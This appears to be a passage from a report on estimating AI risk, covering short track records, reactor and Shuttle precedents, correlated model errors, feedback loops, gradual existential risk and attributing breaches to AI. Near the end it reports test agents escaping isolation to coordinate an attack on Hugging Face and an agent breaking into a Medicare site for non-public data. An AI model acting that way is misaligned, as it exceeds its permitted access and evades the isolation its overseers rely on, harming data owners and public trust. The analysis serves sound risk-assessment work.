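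A newer model with a longer time horizon may well make fewer mistakes per payment. But customers tend to give more capable agents longer jobs and more authority, and attackers can use better agents too. Last year's incidents came from a weaker model doing a different job, so an assessor can't easily tell whether an estimate of this year's risk based on them is too high or too low.

Even a small change to a system can make its track record obsolete. To comply with a workplace-safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the Space Shuttle's external tank. Unexpectedly, more debris then struck the orbiter, and the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80% (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*).

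Forecasts of capabilities could partly replace the missing data, but they are also unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her 14 January prediction that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), compared with 5 for its predecessor, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her original number, but the comparison is loose because the tasks have changed.

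The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An assessor can use the growth rate alone to estimate when her data will be out of date.

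### How estimates for reactors and the Shuttle turned out

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have also had to estimate accident probabilities before there were many accidents, and some of their estimates can now be checked against what later happened. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large probabilistic risk assessment, combined fault trees with event trees, which trace an initial event forward to its outcomes, and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

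Critics attacked the calculations so vigorously that in 1977 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method. According to the NRC's summary, they could not determine whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the study greatly understated the margins of error. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed.

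Science Applications, Inc. defended the study but, like its critics, concluded that it understated its uncertainty. The firm's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* judged the error bars too small by a factor of 13. It also judged the average estimate too pessimistic, most likely by a factor of 12, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 restored the study's reputation, because the analysts had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes. They had not included the misleading control-room instruments, which Benjamin and colleagues consider the main reason the accident progressed to a core melt.

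Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one per 5,000, four times the predicted rate of one per 20,000. The first two happened within 4,000 reactor-years, which at the time implied ten times the predicted rate. In their view, only Fukushima came from a risk the analysts already knew about. One accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction, so the estimates for known risks were about right and most of the error came from risks the analysts hadn't listed.

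The factor of four is rough because it is based on only three accidents. If one in 20,000 had been correct, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. The study also dealt with American reactors, whereas Chernobyl's was a Soviet design. The estimate was still probably too low, though not absurdly so.

The early estimates for the Space Shuttle were much worse. The physicist Richard Feynman examined them as a member of the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials replied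 that those rockets carried no crew, and that with a crew on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

Feynman also objected to how NASA interpreted its successes. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals of the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal would fail. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. When the record is short, near misses like this are some of the best evidence available. An assessor at one of the ten banks would learn more from an afternoon when the agents held each other's payments for an hour and then recovered than from a year without problems.

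*Shuttle Risk Progression*, a 2011 NASA study by Teri Hamlin and colleagues, re-estimated the risk of each past shuttle flight using what the agency had learned in thirty years. collectSPACE, a space-history site, reports the risk as 1 in 9 per flight for the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen, which ended with Challenger. If so, the engineers had been too optimistic by a factor of ten and the managers by a factor of ten thousand. The study's estimates imply between two and three losses in the first 25 flights, and only one occurred. Hindsight may have pushed them up, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

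Safie and Fuller of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center describe how the agency used quantitative methods much more widely after the Challenger accident. Its risk estimates improved but remained inaccurate. A limited probabilistic risk assessment in 1998 put the risk at 1 in 234. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that just before the 87th flight, in 1997, the real risk was about three times what a detailed assessment would have found. Much of the difference came from the risk of debris striking the orbiter during ascent, which destroyed Columbia in 2003.

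Across these programmes, they find that unknown and underappreciated risks commonly add up to four or five times the known ones. This gives a rough idea of how large a buffer to add for hazards missing from a list. Their guidelines, slightly condensed, include these cases:

| Situation | Extra risk, as a multiple of the known risk |
| --- | --- |
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with a risk that has levelled off | 0 |
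| New system with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | About 1 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 |
| Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, and safety a much lower priority | Up to 9 |

The bank with a limit of 2% a year and listed hazards of 1% might place its new AI agent in the third row. The total risk would then be 5%, above its limit, so the bank should reject the agent or add safeguards. The multiples come mostly from rockets, and no one has shown that they hold for AI. They are still a better default than assuming that unlisted hazards add no risk, as a bank does when it only adds up its list.

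The gap closed because engineers found and fixed the cause of each accident. For the launch vehicles and the Shuttle, the total risk fell by half after about 40 flights. An AI supplier that replaces its model every few months may introduce new faults before it has found the old ones.

### Asking experts

When assessors have neither a track record nor a comparable technology to draw on, they can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, covering the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

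For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once assuming that governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. They also judged who is most vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it.

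Without further measures, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 remained at 5% or more.

Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated the risks they worked on. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, such experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record did. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how much the average would vary with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't include any error that they all share, so it is probably too narrow, like the margins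 in the Reactor Safety Study.

The threshold for a catastrophe also affects the results. A loss of $100 billion is very different from a million deaths, and an expert on fraud may have been thinking of the financial loss while an expert on weapons was thinking of the deaths. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They note that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

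A reader also cannot combine the 18 probabilities into the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, which the experts did not estimate. If each probability were exactly 10%, that chance would be 85% with independent catastrophes and 10% with catastrophes that always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues think the catastrophes are probably correlated.

The study's ranking by average severity has the same weakness as a risk priority number. Dangerous capabilities and false information have nearly the same average on the five-point scale (3.49 and 3.44), but their probabilities of catastrophe are 21.5% and 12.8%. The average treats the step from severe to catastrophic as the same size as the step from negligible to minor. The full distributions are more informative and a better starting point for setting priorities.

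The estimates can support a decision that would stay the same even if they were ten times too high. The Shuttle engineers' estimates were wrong by about that factor, though theirs were too low. Saeri and colleagues report that the results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. A 2% chance in five years of an AI-related catastrophe with weapons would still justify substantial spending on prevention. The numbers are too rough to show that a risk has fallen below a limit, or to choose between safeguards whose benefits differ by a few percentage points. They also date from autumn 2025, and at METR's latest doubling rate, time horizons have grown about tenfold since then.

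## Failures that share a cause or spread

Suppose the ten banks have somehow estimated correctly, and each really does have a 1% chance per year of a fault that stops its payments. The supervisor still does not know how likely it is that all seven of supplier A's customers have a fault in the same year. If the faults are independent, she can multiply the seven probabilities:

0.01⁷ = 10⁻¹⁴

That is once in 100 trillion years, which is not credible because the seven banks use the same model. An update that causes errors at one bank will probably cause them at the others. This would be a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes several parts fail together.

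### Adding the shared faults

Reliability engineers have a simple correction, the beta-factor method. They divide each part's failure probability p in two. A share β comes from causes that disable all the parts at once, and the rest comes from causes that disable one part alone. The chance that all n parts fail is then roughly

P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

If a tenth of the banks' faults come from the shared model, β is 0.1 and the first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000 per year, while the second term is negligible. This makes the worst case about 100 billion times as likely as it would be if all faults were independent. A shared fault is also more disruptive because it stops all seven banks at the same moment, whereas independent faults would mostly fall on different days.

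The supervisor's total stays at 0.1 disabled banks per year, but the chance that at least one of the seven has a fault falls from 6.8% to 6.2% because some faults now coincide. A short record is therefore slightly more likely to show no faults with the shared cause than without it.

Nobody has a good way to estimate β for a new AI model, but a rough guess is enough to show the problem. At β = 0.01, all seven banks stop once in 10,000 years, and at β = 0.5, once in 200 years. To match the result for independent failures, β would have to be about one in a trillion. Leaving β out amounts to guessing zero, which is almost certainly the worst guess. The method is still crude because it assumes that a shared fault stops all seven banks, whereas a bad update might not affect two that have not installed it yet.

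A shared cause can also do harm while systems keep running. TU Graz's *Experts Urge Complex Systems Approach to Assess A.I. Risks* (2024) describes how British authorities used an algorithm instead of teachers' predictions to grade school exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. About 40% of students received lower marks than they could reasonably have expected, and those from disadvantaged communities fared worst. A single algorithm can repeat the same mistake across many students at once, which thousands of teachers working separately are unlikely to do.

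Dependence can also distort a single risk estimate. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a new AI model has a 10% chance of being good enough to help with each. If the three chances are independent, the model has a 0.1% chance of being able to help with the whole attack. If one underlying skill determines all three, the chance is 10%. Jackson and colleagues think such capabilities are probably correlated, since a model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at hiding it.

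Most current risk models nevertheless assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. They do so mostly for practical reasons. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise correlations to estimate, so five parameters require 10 and ten require 45. Estimating 45 correlations from almost no data may add more uncertainty than it removes. That is a good reason to use few parameters, but not to set every correlation to zero.

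### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Moving some of supplier A's customers to other suppliers would help against outages, as long as the suppliers do not rent the same data centres. It would help against mistakes, such as releasing a fraudulent payment, only if different models make different mistakes.

Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of matching CVs to jobs. On one leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same answer a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. On the other leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more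 accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the increase is presumably justified, since an applicant who does not suit the job should rank low with every model. But if the models share a mistake, applying to 20 firms does little to protect an applicant from it.

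Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts it. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. With independent errors, fewer than one such question would be expected. Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors, ρ, into a number of independent votes:

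effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could raise that to at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Some shared errors may be differences of opinion, because people also disagree about many of these questions and the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose. But Kohli finds that question difficulty explains only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty.

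*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a legal benchmark, where the questions have firmer answers. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) provides the most useful evidence for estimating β because it reports how often all the models fail together. In a pool of 15 models from nine suppliers, the best was wrong on 7.7% of a mixed set of questions, and all 15 were wrong on 3.3%. So when the best model was wrong, every other model was wrong too more than 40% of the time. On a harder set the figures were 15% and 3%, so the share was 20%. Both shares are above the 10% used in the example for banks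 with the same model.

These percentages are only loosely comparable to β. They are based on 16 and 6 questions, a weaker model makes more errors of its own, and a wrong test answer is a different kind of failure from a bank stopping payments. Still, they suggest that 10% is a cautious assumption.

Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to calculate how often all of them fail. A small example with three models and four questions makes the point. The table lists which models get each question wrong:

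| Question | Case 1 | Case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | Only A | B and C |
| 3 | Only B | A and C |
| 4 | Only C | A and B |

In both cases, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as if the errors were independent. But all three models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in case 1 and on none in case 2. Even an assessor who had accurately measured every pair could not tell the two cases apart.

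In practice, pairwise correlations seem to underestimate how often models all fail together. Chen tested 67 models from 21 suppliers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 5.2% of them (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model that used every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The result also depends on the type of question. The models almost never all failed on multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen asked the same questions without the options, they all failed on 12.7%. With four options and 67 models, at least one model will usually guess the right answer. A payment agent that has to find a fraud by itself is probably closer to the questions without options.

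A bank might instead keep its agent and have a second model check it. If the two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs drawn from 15 models. Choosing the checker from a different family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For error rates of 10% and 5%, that would lower the rate of shared errors from 2.9% to 2.2%, compared with 0.5% for independent models. The measured benefit was proportionally smaller, as pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, different families did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). A checker from another family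 may also be less accurate, which can cancel the gain.

Some evidence is more favourable to diversity. Chen finds that a mixed group of models outperforms repeated answers from one model when their quality is similar. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an exploratory test on 46 science questions, found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared only some of their confident errors, although the comparison was too small to settle much. It mentions flawed questions as a possible explanation for the shared errors. Flawed questions matter for the leaderboards too, because if the official answer is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and they make few other errors to dilute the effect. This could account for part of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found among accurate models.

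Using models from different suppliers probably reduces shared mistakes somewhat, but an assessor who treats the models as independent will badly underestimate how often they make the same mistake. Using different suppliers should help much more with outages, since an outage at supplier A leaves supplier B's servers running.

### Do AI traders copy one another?

In financial markets, decisions can also depend on one another because traders can see and copy what others do. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested whether AI agents do this. The two Federal Reserve economists repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals, using four language models instead of people. According to slides on the Dallas Fed's website, traders took turns over eight periods to buy or sell an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each informed trader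 received a private hint that was right 70% of the time. Traders herd if they ignore their own hint and follow the market.

The AI agents herded less than the human professionals. Depending on the version of the experiment, they followed their private hint in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Earlier trades led them to ignore the hint in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and they then tended to trade against the market. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders likewise kept prices close to an asset's real value in an experiment that usually produces bubbles with human traders.

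Both results are reassuring about copying but less so about shared causes, because traders who never look at each other can still make the same trade if they use the same model. Hansen and Lee say they did not study this, but one of their variations hints at it. When they used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions. Human traders also have associations with red and green, but a bank can hire traders who differ in how easily such associations mislead them. In the other experiment, the AI traders' final results also varied less than people's.

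Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied the shared causes directly. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value explained. What remained was correlated across models, and more strongly so for more capable ones. The capability result is tentative, because seven models yield only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. If the remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the average of N traders has variance

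(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but does not change the second. In this experiment, the second term was about half the variance of a single model.

Ross and colleagues then ran a simulated market with AI traders and traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the market rose, because they all pushed it toward that value. In another version, every AI trader read eight comments per round claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders, the pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

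This setup is close to a worst case because each market contained only one AI model, the comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, and nobody was there to profit by betting against them. But the result explains how the same correlation can produce good behaviour in normal conditions and bad behaviour in a crisis. Anyone testing the agents in normal conditions would have counted the correlation as a benefit.

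Other experiments have produced mixed results. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders show patterns familiar from research on human investors. An ECB working paper finds that when each investor's best choice depends on what the others will do, AI investors form different beliefs about the others, and the outcome becomes hard to predict. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. For now, assessors have little basis for assuming that AI agents will either herd or calm a market.

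### Cascades and feedback loops

A cascade is a process in which one failure triggers others in connected parts. It can follow a common-cause failure. If an outage at supplier A stops seven banks, the three that use supplier B may run short of cash because the seven owe them money. This can happen even though the three chose a different supplier and their agents work perfectly.

An event tree can represent a simple cascade. The analyst starts with the outage, adds a branch for whether the eighth bank runs short, then one for whether the ninth does, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. The method fails for the banks' feedback loop, in which late payments lead to more late payments, because a path through the tree cannot return to its starting point.

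The analyst could draw the loop as a series of rounds, with new branches for each one. With two possible outcomes per round, ten rounds give 1,024 endings and twenty give more than a million. Every branch needs a probability, which depends on how much money is missing by then. Bayesian networks, diagrams of variables and their causal links, also can't contain loops in their standard form. Jackson and colleagues say that modellers can add copies of each variable for successive points in time, but that this greatly increases the number of values to estimate.

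A much simpler calculation shows how large the effect of a loop can be. Suppose that every euro missing in one round causes g more euros to go missing in the next. Engineers call g the loop gain. An initial shortfall of 1 then grows to

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), for g between 0 and 1

At g = 0.5 the initial shortfall doubles, and at g = 0.9 it grows tenfold. The table compares the full effect of a €1 million shortfall with the estimate of an assessor who counts the shortfall and its first knock-on effect, then stops:

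| Loop gain | First knock-on effect only | Full effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | €1 million | €1 million |
| 0.5 | €1.5 million | €2 million |
| 0.9 | €1.9 million | €10 million |
| 0.95 | €1.95 million | €20 million |
| 0.99 | €1.99 million | €100 million |
| 1 or more | €2 million or more | Grows until something stops it |

The middle column barely changes in the range where the right-hand column rises steeply. Small errors in g also matter more when it is near 1. An assessor who estimates g at 0.90 when it is 0.95 will get half the true total. Some loops dampen a shock instead. If banks responded to a €1 shortage by lending an extra 50 cents, g would be −0.5 and the formula would give a total of only 67 cents.

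Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put this into a general theory of AI agents that share a model and react to one another. (Lee is also a co-author of the herding experiment.) Harm in such a group, they write, is "a fixed point rather than a sum". In the simplest case, the total x consists of the initial shock s plus what the total itself causes:

x = s + gx, so x = s/(1 − g)

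Adding up the agents' separate risks gives only s. In the paper's theory, a shared model creates a minimum level of risk that doesn't depend on the number of agents, and the agents' reactions multiply it. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it describes fitting the theory to real data as an open problem.

They also consider agents that follow each other more closely under stress. This seems realistic for the ten banks, whose agents might ignore a late payment on a quiet day but react strongly to one in a week of bad news. If the gain is 0.5 on ordinary days and 0.9 in a crisis, a supervisor who measures it on ordinary days will underestimate the effect of a crisis by a factor of five.

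### Tight coupling and tipping points

The damage a loop does also depends on how fast it runs. With a gain of 0.9, about 22 rounds produce 90% of the full effect. If the banks' clerks reviewed held payments once an hour, someone would have most of a day to notice and call the other banks. Agents that react every second would reach 90% in under half a minute.

The sociologist Charles Perrow called systems like the second one tightly coupled. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he described systems in which one step quickly follows another, there is little slack, and operators have few ways to pause or improvise. He also considered whether a system is complex, meaning that its parts interact in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely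 coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads to others. Perrow placed nuclear plants among the systems with both properties. He argued that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable in the long run, and called them "normal" for this reason, although they may be rare.

He was also sceptical of adding safeguards, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. For example, the rule requiring the banks' agents to hold back payments to a weak bank is a safeguard, but it creates the loop.

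Perrow's critics point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which have run for long periods with few serious accidents despite being complex and fast. His theory also has no agreed scale for either property, so it is hard to say what record would refute it. The theory seems more useful as design advice. For example, the banks could require a ten-minute wait before an agent holds a payment to another bank. The wait need not change the gain, but it would give a person time to intervene. It would also let some money go to a bank that is about to fail.

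A system has a tipping point if a small change near some threshold makes a large and often lasting difference. A loop gain of 1 is one such threshold. Suppose a shortfall of €1 anywhere makes each of the nine other banks hold back 10 cents in payments. The gain is 0.9, and the shortfall grows to €10. If each bank holds back 11 cents, the gain is 0.99 and the shortfall grows to €100. At 12 cents, the gain is 1.08 and the shortfall grows until the banks have no more payments to withhold.

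No single bank would notice much difference between 10 and 12 cents. Each might make that change in a routine update and correctly record it as slightly more cautious, because it lowers the bank's own risk of lending to a failing bank. The supervisor would see ten assessments, each showing slightly less risk. Real banks are not identical, so the threshold also depends on who owes money to whom, and network models can account for this.

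### Harm that builds up slowly

The loops in a payment system can play out in an afternoon, but other failures develop slowly. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* distinguishes sudden failures, such as a blackout after an error in an AI-run power grid, from slow erosion, such as growing political polarisation through social media. Conventional risk assessment is particularly bad at capturing slow erosion because there may be no event to list.

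Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies this to the largest risks, those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most writers on the subject have imagined a decisive event, such as a takeover by an AI far more capable than people. Kasirzadeh describes another path, in which many smaller harms, such as manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses, gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a fairly modest shock can start a cascade from which society does not recover. Her definition includes a final triggering event but no single decisive cause, because the same shock would have done little damage twenty years earlier.

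A hypothetical calculation shows why adding up separate risks gives the wrong total here. Suppose a society suffers one shock a year, and the chance that the shock exceeds size x is e⁻ˣ. The society can absorb shocks up to size 7, so its chance of collapse is e⁻⁷, or about 0.09% a year. Then ten AI-related setbacks each lower that limit by 0.5.

Together, the ten setbacks lower the limit from 7 to 2 and raise the annual risk from 0.09% to e⁻², or 13.5%. Each setback multiplies the risk by about 1.65, so ten multiply it by almost 150. An assessor who examines any one setback alone finds that it raises the risk to only 0.15%, which looks tolerable. If she adds up the ten increases, she gets a total risk of about 0.7%. Fariba Karimi, a researcher whose work the TU Graz release describes, similarly warns that long-term risks are not a linear combination of short-term ones.

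The calculation assumes that the society never recovers from setbacks. If it regained 0.5 a year through better laws, habits and technical defences, yearly setbacks would not accumulate. The likelihood of Kasirzadeh's path therefore depends on whether AI does damage faster than societies repair it, and nobody has measured either rate. She also leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work. Her argument shows that a list of individually tolerable harms does not prove safety, but it does not show that the harms are adding up to a catastrophe.

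### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Together they reached several milestones that, in METR's judgment, even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

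This is direct evidence against assessing agents one at a time. Testing a single agent estimates what it can do and how often it misbehaves. Multiplying that rate by 1,200 gives the expected number of separate incidents, but this is correct only if the agents stay separate. Here the assumption of independence rested on the agents being isolated, and that isolation failed. The group could do things that no individual test had shown, so no way of combining the test results would have predicted them.

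METR cautions that it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were without further experiments, or how much of the coordination helped the agents. One incident at one company is also weak evidence of how often such incidents will happen. Testing single agents is still worthwhile, because a group of agents that cannot do much individually, or that reliably refuse to join in, is presumably less dangerous. But assessors also need to test groups, including ones that agents were not supposed to form.

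Even specialists tend to think first of agents acting alone. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the typical public case six months earlier involved a single agent. Before seeing the evidence, Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that a few agents had misbehaved separately or had all come from one original agent.

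## Tracing harm back to AI

Suppose the ten banks have used their payment agents for five years, and payments have stopped four times. The banks had estimated a 1% chance per bank per year of a stoppage caused by an agent, so they expected about 0.5 such stoppages over 50 bank-years. That estimate may well be right if the agents caused none of the four, but it is almost certainly too low if they caused all four. Independent faults at that rate would produce four or more stoppages only about 0.2% of the time.

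Without attribution, the banks cannot correct their old estimate, and other banks that want to use such agents have no base rate to start from. Nobody has much reason to pay for a better agent, either, if supplier A can blame the banks' settings and the banks can blame the supplier or each other's late payments.

### The world without AI

To find out how much harm AI caused, an assessor has to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI, which is called the counterfactual. In a single case this may be impossible, as with the loan application that both a model and a loan officer reviewed. Large numbers make it easier. Suppose a bank used to turn down 1,000 of every 10,000 applicants and turns down 1,200 once it starts using a model. If nothing else has changed, the model accounts for 200 rejections, although nobody can say which 200. The excess fraction expresses this as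 a share:

excess fraction = (observed − expected) / observed

Here it is 200/1,200, or about 17%.

Estimates of the harm AI causes depend on whether the comparison removes one model or all of them. Suppose fraudsters can choose among three equally good models. If one disappears, they switch to another, so no single model adds any fraud, even if the three together account for much of it. Each supplier can truthfully report that its model adds almost nothing to what is already on the market. That comparison is reasonable for a supplier deciding whether to release a model, but a regulator who wants to know how much fraud AI causes has to estimate how much would occur without any of the three.

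### A surge of data breaches in Japan

Companies in Japan must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, within three to five days of discovering it. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the news site Nippon.com, the commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026. From April to June it had received fewer than 200 a month. At 200 a month, 16 days of October would have brought about 103 reports, so the excess fraction is at least

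(830 − 103) / 830 ≈ 88%

The result depends on the choice of baseline. Reports had already risen to 212 in July, 235 in August and 303 in September, according to the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent trends in such leaks. The table compares four baselines:

| Baseline | Expected reports in 16 days | Excess fraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
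| Average for fiscal 2025 (1,256 in the year) | 55 | 93% |
| April to June 2026 (514 in 91 days) | 90 | 89% |
| September 2026 (303) | 162 | 81% |
| September's growth of 29% continues in October | 202 | 76% |

The excess is large with every baseline, so something clearly changed, but none of these percentages measures AI's share. Nippon.com's staff write only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. Attackers could have produced the same excess by finding a flaw in a popular program, as could companies that checked their own systems after news of other breaches.

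One attack can also lead to many reports. *Double Trouble* mentions attacks on cloud providers that affect several customers, and the commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. On 28 October, Sony Life, the retailer Don Quijote, the game publisher Bandai Namco and Kyushu University were among those that disclosed possible leaks, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The disclosures alone do not show how many separate attacks there were.

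AI's share can depend heavily on whether reports or attacks are counted. Suppose 300 of the 830 reports came from customers of one cloud provider hit by a single attack, and each of the other reports described a separate attack. If AI helped only with the attack on the provider, it would account for 36% of the reports but only one of 531 attacks, or 0.2%.

AI could also have caused more breaches than the excess. Some attackers were presumably already using AI in the spring, so it would have caused part of the baseline too. Defenders also use AI, and if it caused 800 breaches and prevented 100 others, the total would rise by only 700.

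AI's share of the damage is a separate question. The reports from April to mid-October cover about 260 million people, counting each person once for every incident that affected them. Six of the 2,094 incidents account for at least 60 million of that total. An investigator with limited time would learn more about the damage from those six than from a few hundred smaller ones.

### What incident records leave out

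Investigators could estimate AI's share of the harm more precisely if records showed which attacks involved AI. Jackson and colleagues report that the portals that track software vulnerabilities typically omit this, even when other sources have confirmed AI's role. Incident data often show that an attack occurred but not what tools the attacker used. Adding a field for AI would help only partly, because malicious code can look the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and the victim may have no way to tell.

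Databases of AI incidents have the opposite problem, since they include only cases in which someone has noticed AI. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried about selection effects, such as developers publicising their successes and keeping quiet about failures. Such effects can badly distort the apparent share of cases that involve AI. Suppose AI plays a part in 200 of 600 frauds, or 33%. If journalists cover 30% of the frauds that involve AI and 10% of the rest, a database built from their articles will contain 60 frauds that involve AI and 40 that don't, so AI's share will appear to be 60%.

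The bias can also reverse over time. Once AI-assisted fraud is ordinary, journalists may lose interest in it, and recorded cases can fall even as actual cases rise. The workshop's experts added that damage estimates vary widely between sources, which makes backtesting difficult even where records exist.

### Late reports: the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards and had been assigned to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed the breach from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

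| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
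| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces it | 97 |

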